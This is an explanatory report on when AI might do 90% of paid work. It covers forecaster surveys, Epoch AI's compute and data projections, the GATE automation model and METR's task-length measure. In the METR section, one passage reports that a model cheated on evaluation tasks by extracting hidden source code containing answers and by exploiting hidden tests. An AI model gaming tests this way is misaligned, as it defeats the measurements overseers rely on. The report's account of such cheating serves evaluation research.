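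An earlier LEAP question shows how this kind of wording can cause confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) records that the institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But the question had asked panelists to predict how the panel would judge progress. A panelist could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*. The 23% is therefore not a probability of near-superhuman AI by 2030, although it is easy to find quoted as one.

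The panel has since moved on to AI's major risks, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and then to its benefits, so the spring figures predate the models released in autumn 2026.

### Forecasters who expect it sooner

Prediction markets, on which people bet on future events, gave earlier dates than either survey. In early 2026, their central estimates for AGI were in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The contracts define AGI in various ways, and few of the definitions involve a share of paid work.

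In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses a definition of AGI closer to the 90% threshold: AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A straight line between the first two figures gives about 32% by the end of 2029. His main reason is that AI already seems clever enough for most such work, and that its remaining weaknesses, such as confusion and a poor grasp of its own situation, are shrinking quickly. His dates could be too late if AI speeds up its own development, or too early if, for example, AI can't learn on the job as people do. His definition is stricter than one based on tasks because it requires AI to do whole jobs, but it leaves out physical work.

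The Cybernews poll gave the earliest dates. Besides the 22% who thought that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. So about two thirds of respondents dated AGI to October 2031 or earlier. Yet 52% also said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, which implies that many respondents expect one soon. With only 103 respondents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points even if the sample was random. The poll defined superintelligence as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of fields. Six percent said that it already existed, and 21% expected it in six to ten years.

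Company leaders have mostly been more optimistic than the surveys, though they too mean different things:

- Elon Musk, who runs xAI, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". He didn't define it. The deadline of 31 December 2029 falls 1,925 days after his essay, so even two thousand days would slightly miss it.
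- Dario Amodei wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.
- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in March 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, which means 2030 to 2035.

Musk's guess was wrong on any ordinary reading, since two months before his date the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed one freelance project in forty. Amodei's statement is hard to score because "as early as" commits him to so little, but Epoch AI's staff were still rejecting the best models' work in November 2026. Leaders also have an interest in talking up their products to investors. Even so, they haven't been as wrong as the surveys might suggest. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the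 vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, but on the questions we can now check, the panel has done worse than the leaders.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd, who wrote the original version of the 80,000 Hours guide and sits on the LEAP panel, scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that mainly company leaders were too optimistic, though only slightly. Developments that these leaders predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

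| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (hard maths problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: about 3 hours | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
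| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's. He expected AI's score on FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030, and it nearly did so more than three years early. He attributes his underestimate to two mistakes. First, he assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow about halfway back to its earlier rate. Second, he judged gains at low scores by percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

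An older tournament had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022 (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*), with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

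In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. A year later the median forecast was about 2054, according to Todd, even though the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved five years closer. Researchers were in effect predicting that machines would do every task better than people about 12 years before solving a famous maths problem, which makes it hard to take either date literally.

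In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result, and doing so could take years. If it holds up, the researchers' median forecast was nearly three decades too late. LEAP's experts were less pessimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance on his version of the question by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in maths. When he made his forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

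Moving every AGI forecast forward by the same amount would be a mistake. Todd scored many of these forecasts before their deadlines, which makes forecasters look too cautious, because a forecast for December 2026 can be proved too low in July but can't be proved too high until December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still turn out too high. FrontierMath, the Olympiad and the Millennium problems are also all maths, so getting all three wrong should count as closer to one error than three.

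Forecasters raised their expectations only slightly over nine months in which AI beat many of their forecasts. Among panelists who answered LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. The average for superforecasters, who had underestimated AI progress by more, rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The small change could reflect stubbornness, or the forecasters may never have thought that maths scores were strong evidence about AI's effect on society.

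### Why the errors may not carry over to the economy

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and so far they have been right. Neither changed visibly as AI went from failing most FrontierMath problems to solving nearly all of them.

This is partly because the tests with the largest forecast errors consist of problems with checkable answers, which suit reinforcement learning best. In the table of forecasts, the error was 62 percentage points on FrontierMath but 1.7 on AI-assisted work. The deadlines and scales differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is what one would expect if progress in maths carries over only partly to ordinary work. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because it beat most forecasts. That suggests customers find AI useful even though GDP hasn't moved.

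The other part is adoption. Alexander gives only a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance that it will within ten. Firms have to buy the systems, fit them into their work and satisfy regulators. LEAP's experts also seem to expect slow adoption. Portfolio reports that they predict AI will assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030.

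If GDP has stayed flat because AI is much better at maths than at work, the later survey dates for the 90% threshold may be about right. But if it has stayed flat because firms are slow to adopt AI, AI could reach the threshold without any visible effect on GDP, since the threshold depends on what AI can do. A forecaster who was right about GDP in 2026 may therefore still be wrong about capability in 2029.

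In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET, a US database of occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded on more than 70%. AI was therefore improving at ordinary written work as well as at maths, though by far less. Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, success rates will reach 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

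That range includes 90%, but success here means work of "minimally sufficient" quality, which is a lower bar than outperforming the person who would otherwise have done it. The study also covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly do in text. Still, the projection is much more optimistic about 2030 than either large survey, and it is based on the kind of work that the 90% threshold covers.

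## Epoch AI's projections of compute and data to 2030

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power and data companies could put into AI by 2030, and what AI could probably do as a result. *AI in 2030*, its 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the largest AI models of 2030 will use about a thousand times the training compute of the largest in 2025, and finds no obstacle that would clearly prevent this. Epoch AI doesn't claim to know whether that much compute would be enough for AI to match people at every mental task. Its GATE model links compute to automation and, with default settings, reportedly projects that AI will be able to do 69% of tasks by 2030.

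### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a widely used version in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate by training many models. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. As its budget grows, it does best by increasing both at about the same rate.

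If α and β are both about 0.3, close to the fitted values, the part of the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. Ten times the compute removes about 29% of that part. Another tenfold increase removes 29% of what is left, or 21% of the original amount, so steady progress requires compute to grow exponentially. Halving the part above E takes about a hundred times the compute. Compute grew by roughly that factor at each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to the Oxford researcher Toby Ord in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025).

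Better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute. *GATE* (2025), the paper on Epoch AI's automation model, cites studies in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. "Effective compute" counts these savings as if they were extra hardware.

### Why lower loss doesn't give a share of tasks

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it does the work employers pay for. Because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, a model could get much better at the few words that determine whether a contract is sound while its loss barely changed.

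Benchmarks are closer to real work, but their link to compute is weaker. Epoch AI finds that once models start to improve on a test, more compute usually keeps raising their scores. While models are guessing at random, nobody can tell how much compute they need to start improving. Even on GPQA, a popular set of hard science questions, differences in training compute account for less than half of the variation in scores.

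Epoch AI says that compute cannot be used to predict when AI will match skilled people at every mental task, because existing tests may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and on some tasks AI had shown no progress to extrapolate. Its example of such a task in 2025 was proving a substantial new theorem without help, which AI has already done if OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds up. Epoch AI also thought AI might solve FrontierMath as early as 2027. This forecast was too cautious, as were the surveys' forecasts about maths.

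The projections also leave out any large speed-up from AI doing AI research. But more compute would help little if today's architecture is fundamentally wrong, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues.

### How much compute the largest run could use

Epoch AI reports that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the largest run in mid-2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, four and a half years of fivefold growth gives 5 × 10^26 × 5^4.5, or about 7 × 10^29 FLOP, by the end of 2029. Epoch's round figure for 2030 is 10^29. Small differences in the growth rate can explain the gap.

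| Growth per year | Largest run at the end of 2029 (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 7 × 10^29 | Top of the historical range |
| 4x | 3 × 10^29 | Bottom of the historical range |
| 3.2x | 9 × 10^28 | Power use keeps growing on trend, but runs stop getting longer |
| 2.3x | 2 × 10^28 | Runs grow only as fast as the stock of AI chips did up to 2025 |

The 3.2x row follows from Epoch AI's energy figures. The largest runs' power draw has grown 2.1-fold a year, but their energy use has grown about threefold because runs have also become longer. Since compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, the computation per unit of energy must have grown about 1.5-fold. Epoch AI thinks run lengths may have settled at around two months, since a run that starts later with better chips and methods could outperform a longer one. If runs stop getting longer, compute grows by 2.1 × 1.5, or about 3.2-fold a year.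 Reaching 7 × 10^29 would then require power or efficiency to grow faster than it has.

### Power, chips, delays and money

On the current trend, the largest run would draw about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Only the largest power plants produce that much. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second and draws 700 watts, so 10 gigawatts could power 14 million of them. In two months at full speed, they would perform about 7 × 10^28 operations. Real runs are less efficient because chips spend time waiting for data and cooling takes power, but chips in 2029 will be better than the H100. A run of 7 × 10^29 FLOP on the same power in the same two months would need about ten times the H100's peak computation per watt.

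Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to use at least several gigawatts of power. Companies can add power quickly with solar panels and batteries or with gas generators that bypass the grid. They can also split a training run between data centres, as Google did for Gemini Ultra.

Chips looked like a tighter limit in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that the total computing capacity of the world's leading AI chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, and that a frontier training run occupied about 2.5% of it. If that growth continued and the compute used per run grew fivefold a year without runs getting longer, one run would occupy about 82% of the world's capacity by the end of 2029, more than any company is likely to get. If compute per run grew fourfold a year instead, the share would be 30%.

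Newer data make chips look less scarce. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI finding that global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that rate held throughout, a training run on a trend of fivefold annual growth would need only 17% of capacity at the end of 2029. But the rate may not hold, since a new chip factory takes about two years to build.

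AI developers also need chips for inference, the computation used to run a finished model, which takes up 60–80% of their compute. Epoch AI doesn't expect inference to crowd out training, because a better-trained model needs less inference for the same result. For example, a company might use 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training cut inference by 90%, the company could get the same output with 10 units of each, reducing its total from 101 units to 20.

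Communication delays are harder to judge. Training updates the model many times, each update has to wait for the one before, and the chips have to exchange results during every update. If an update took at least one second, two months would allow only about five million updates, however many chips the company had. The company could use more data in each update, but beyond some point the extra data improves the model very little. *GATE* cites an estimate by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) that such delays could severely limit training beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Both 10^29 and 7 × 10^29 fall inside that range, so delays could already be a serious problem in 2029 or could still be irrelevant. Splitting a run between distant sites to get enough power would make the delays worse.

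Epoch AI considers money the largest uncertainty. The chips and buildings for a training run in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP, though the same hardware would also serve other purposes. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that spending plans already supported the trend until 2028. After that, investors would have to believe that still larger models would pay off. Epoch AI argued that investors might believe this, since AI companies' revenue was growing two- to threefold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Revenue has since beaten most forecasts, so funding looks like a weaker obstacle than it did. A disappointing generation of models could still end the growth, because it would hurt both revenue and investors' expectations.

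### Whether the data will run out

Epoch AI estimates that people have written between 10^14 and 10^15 tokens of publicly available text. Training datasets for language models have grown 2.7-fold a year, so the largest training runs could plausibly use all of this text before 2027.

A common rule of thumb from the 2022 work on scaling laws is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so under this rule C is about 0.3 × D². A run of 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 × 10^14 tokens, and there might be just enough text for that. A run of 7 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 1.5 × 10^15 tokens, more than the highest estimate of the total stock of text.

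Images, video and audio might increase the supply of training data tenfold or more. They could help AI with the visual tasks it does badly on in the Remote Labor Index, but it is unclear how much a model learns about accounting or law from video.

The other source is synthetic data, which models generate themselves. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were producing around 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. A company can select the good output by, for example, testing generated code or having another model judge the material. A small amount of human work can then yield much more training data. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on trillions of generated tokens, starting from only tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems. However, a model that learns from its own attempts may mostly become more reliable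 at things it could already do occasionally. Epoch AI is uncertain how broad and lasting the benefits will be.

Synthetic data, like reinforcement learning in general, works best for tasks with checkable answers. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord says this limits reinforcement learning to a subset of skills.

Long tasks are hard to train on even when someone can check the result. A model that learns to predict text gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it typically gets one score at the end of an attempt. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute. Longer tasks require more work for each score and make it harder to tell from the score which steps were good. Human examples are presumably scarce too, because professionals publish finished reports and designs but rarely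 the months of decisions behind them.

For physical work, companies can't simply collect examples from the internet or have a language model write them. Robots have to gather much of the data by handling real objects, and *GATE* notes that such data can be especially costly. Epoch AI is probably right that companies will have enough data to keep training larger general-purpose models until 2030, but they could still lack data on the physical tasks that AI must master to pass the 90% threshold if all paid work counts.

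### How GATE turns compute into a share of tasks

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates a loop in which investment pays for compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output pays for more compute. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on effective compute C:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here f₀ is the share that machines could already do at the start, C₀ is the compute at which the share begins to rise, and T is the compute at which AI can do everything. Below C₀ the share stays at f₀, and above T it is 100%. In between, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points.

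*GATE* sets f₀ to 10% and T to 10^36.5 FLOP by default. It derives C₀ from the FLOP gap fraction, which is the share of the logarithmic distance between the largest run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10^25 FLOP) and T that is taken up by the rise from f₀ to 100%. A fraction of 55% puts C₀ at about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute after that adds about 15 percentage points.

The formula uses effective compute, so the raw compute of a training run has to be converted first. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, they multiply compute by 32 between the start of 2025 and the end of 2029. Letting the model use more computation on each answer multiplies compute by up to another 316 under the default settings. With the full factor of 316, a run of 7 × 10^29 FLOP counts as 7 × 10^33, and the formula gives 60%.

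This is fairly close to the result people quote from Epoch AI's interactive version of the model. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence II*, an essay on Substack, reports that the default settings give 69% automation by 2030 and 100% by 2034. The formula gives 67% if algorithms double in efficiency every nine months. The essay also reports that "conservative" settings give 51% in 2030, 81% in 2035 and 100% by 2040. If automation rises linearly between these figures, GATE reaches 90% in late 2032 with the default settings and around 2037 with the conservative ones, both after the 2030 deadline.

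The result depends heavily on T, which *GATE* allows to be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41. The table applies the formula at the end of 2029, with the other settings unchanged.

| Compute needed to automate everything (T) | Share automated with a 10^29 run | Share automated with a 7 × 10^29 run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 100% | 100% |
| 10^34 | 80% | 97% |
| 10^35 | 65% | 80% |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 47% | 60% |
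| 10^38 | 34% | 45% |
| 10^41 | 14% | 24% |

With the larger run, AI reaches 90% by the deadline if T is about 2 × 10^34 or less, around 130 times below the default. Nobody has measured T, and the default comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used biological comparisons, such as the computation performed by a human brain or by evolution. Epoch AI describes the results of such comparisons as highly variable. The FLOP gap fraction matters less, since moving it across its recommended range, from 0.4 to 0.8, changes the larger run's result at the default T from 45% to 72%.

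The formula can also be tested sooner. On the same assumptions, AI could do only about 14% of tasks at the end of 2026, so nearly all of the rise to 60% would happen in the following three years. If AI can already do much more than 14%, the default T is probably too high or automation begins earlier than the model assumes.

GATE's model of the economy is much less realistic than its arithmetic. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, says that the default run immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. The podcast episode *Techno prophets try macroeconomics* points out that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in the same run. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the default leaves out three brakes that users can switch on: investors' uncertainty, companies' failure to capture all the benefits of their research,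 and workers' difficulty in changing jobs.

The more serious problem for the 90% threshold is that GATE treats physical and mental tasks alike. It assumes that, given enough compute, AI without a body can replace people at every task. It also leaves out data shortages. Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions. The 69% figure follows from one guess about T, so it is not an independent reason to expect automation by 2030.

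### Ord's argument about cost

Ord doubts that companies can keep turning compute into better AI at an affordable price. He compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helped about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for o1 and its successor, o3, fits this estimate.

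He then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Earlier studies suggest that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the size of one step between GPT models, improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning would take a million times the compute, because it needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does.

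This inefficiency didn't matter at first, because companies used so little compute for reinforcement learning. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute adds only about 9% to the total. But a chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total compute by 5.5. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase would require replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and then using five years of the world's electricity.

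That leaves inference, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model. If an answer takes 30 times as much reasoning, it costs about 30 times as much, and attracting more customers doesn't spread that cost as it does for training. Ord also thinks extra inference gives a model more time without making it more intelligent. In the *discussion thread*, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so the rapid progress of 2026 is consistent with his prediction.

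Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that high prices don't last. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, as smaller models learn from larger ones, reasoning gets shorter and chips improve. For instance, in April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI objects that Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* considered only models that were the best available at release, which hides how cheap their abilities later become.

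The institute concedes part of his argument. It agrees that more inference is often a more efficient way to solve problems already within a model's reach, and that harder tasks often need longer outputs. It also accepts that costs may appear to fall faster on benchmarks than they do in practice, because small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle.

Epoch AI argues that Ord's evidence on reinforcement learning is weak. He estimated slopes from a few points on charts without numbered axes, and OpenAI had little reason to make training efficient while it was still cheap. In one later study, a better method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a standard one, though at a much smaller scale. If OpenAI's slope doubled, reinforcement learning would gain as much from added compute as inference does, and an improvement the size of one GPT step would take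 a thousand times the compute instead of a million. Epoch AI projects that training compute will grow by about a thousandfold between 2025 and 2030, so companies that relied on reinforcement learning alone would still get only about one such step by 2030, apart from further gains in efficiency.

Ord's argument about inference matters mainly if the 90% threshold takes cost into account. If it does, an AI that initially cost a hundred times the human wage would have to exist by the end of 2027 to match that wage before 2030, assuming costs fell tenfold a year. If costs fell fivefold a year, it would have to exist by early 2027.

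## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

METR rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The best models' horizon rose from about four minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in early 2026, and at recent growth rates it would reach years of work before the end of 2029. METR's figures come mostly from software tasks that a program can score. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest far shorter horizons on everyday research work.

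### How METR computes a time horizon

The tasks mostly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria. A long task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, can count as one long task.

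METR measures the length of most tasks by paying professionals to do them as fast as they can, with the same instructions and generally the same tools as the AI. They average about five years of relevant experience. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times from these professionals, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

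An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the probability that the AI completes a task that takes a person time t. P is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The constant β sets how fast P falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 80% on the same curve.

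Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58. The curve predicts that the model completes about 71% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks, so its success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer.

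Tasks of the same length also differ a lot in difficulty for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Growth since GPT-4

Most of the values below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The value for o3 comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, so the values aren't perfectly comparable.

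| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (upper limit over 20 hours) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66 hours) |
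| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR later put the possible faster doubling time at four months in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates growth of about tenfold a year after METR's January update, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027 because, as Ord argues, companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning so cheaply.

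The table supports some acceleration. The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every 3.4 months from o1 to Opus 4.6. Because the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide, the second figure could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.8 months, even if the value for o1 is exact. That whole range is still shorter than seven months.

A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from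 GPT-4 to o1 was in this easier range. The faster growth since then is more impressive because it came mainly on tasks whose difficulty does increase with length.

The acceleration may not extend far beyond software, though. Epoch AI also found that AI progress had sped up, but its measures mostly covered programming and mathematics.

### Why the newest models are hard to measure

METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, because the point where success turns into failure determines the horizon. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little to set an upper limit on its estimate, and the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

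Cheating is another problem. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs. Counting them as failures could underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

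The human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post from 29 November, tested how much this matters. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike leaves the growth rate unchanged. But if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, the estimated growth rate could also be wrong, and the public data don't allow a test of this.

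METR released its latest update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assess public models on abilities that matter for AI research, and they add in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

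Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR had them design new tests of AI, but according to a second-hand account, its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Two exercises are too few to show how far models' judgement lags behind their coding, but Epoch AI's staff found the same weakness when they gave models tasks from their own jobs.

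Longer tasks remove the old limit on what METR can measure, but they are harder to time and grade. Paying several professionals to spend weeks on the same task is expensive, and estimating how long they would take is less reliable than timing them. Open-ended work also needs human graders, who can disagree about whether the AI succeeded.

### What the trend implies for December 2029

If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every d months, it will be 16 × 2^(45/d) hours at the end of 2029, 45 months later. Doubling every four months gives about 39,000 hours, or 19 years of full-time work. Doubling every seven months gives about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work. Growing tenfold every year gives about 90,000 hours, or 43 years of full-time work.

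The starting value is also uncertain. Judging by the interval for Opus 4.6, the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. On the four-month trend, those two values lead to about 12,000 and 160,000 hours. The difference is smaller in calendar time. Starting at 5 hours instead of 66 delays reaching any given horizon by about 15 months on the four-month trend and 26 months on the seven-month trend.

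METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 far better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve. As of September 2026, it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But a few years of steady growth are weak evidence about tasks thousands of times longer than any in the data. It is also unclear what a 19-year horizon would mean, because nobody can time people on such tasks, and hardly any paid work consists of a single 19-year task that people can't easily divide among themselves.

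The 90% threshold doesn't require AI to complete tasks that long. Typical tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index take a professional a day or two. If METR's horizons applied to all digital work, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete more than half of the index's projects of median length. Claude Fable 5, a later model from the same company as Mythos Preview, completed only 15.8% of all the projects, and it did no worse on longer ones, contrary to what METR's curve would predict. Task length is therefore probably not the main obstacle to AI meeting the threshold.

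### Other work, higher reliability and messier tasks

METR says that a long horizon on its tasks doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, partly because AI's abilities are so uneven. METR also looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer through its ordinary interface. It found similar exponential trends but horizons of different lengths, although the data for many of these tests were less robust. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

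If AI's horizon in an occupation is 1,000 times shorter than in software, it is ten doublings behind. If it grows at the same rate, it will trail software by 40 months on the faster trend and by nearly six years on the slower one. Growth could also be slower in such occupations, because the 2024 acceleration came in areas where companies could check answers automatically.

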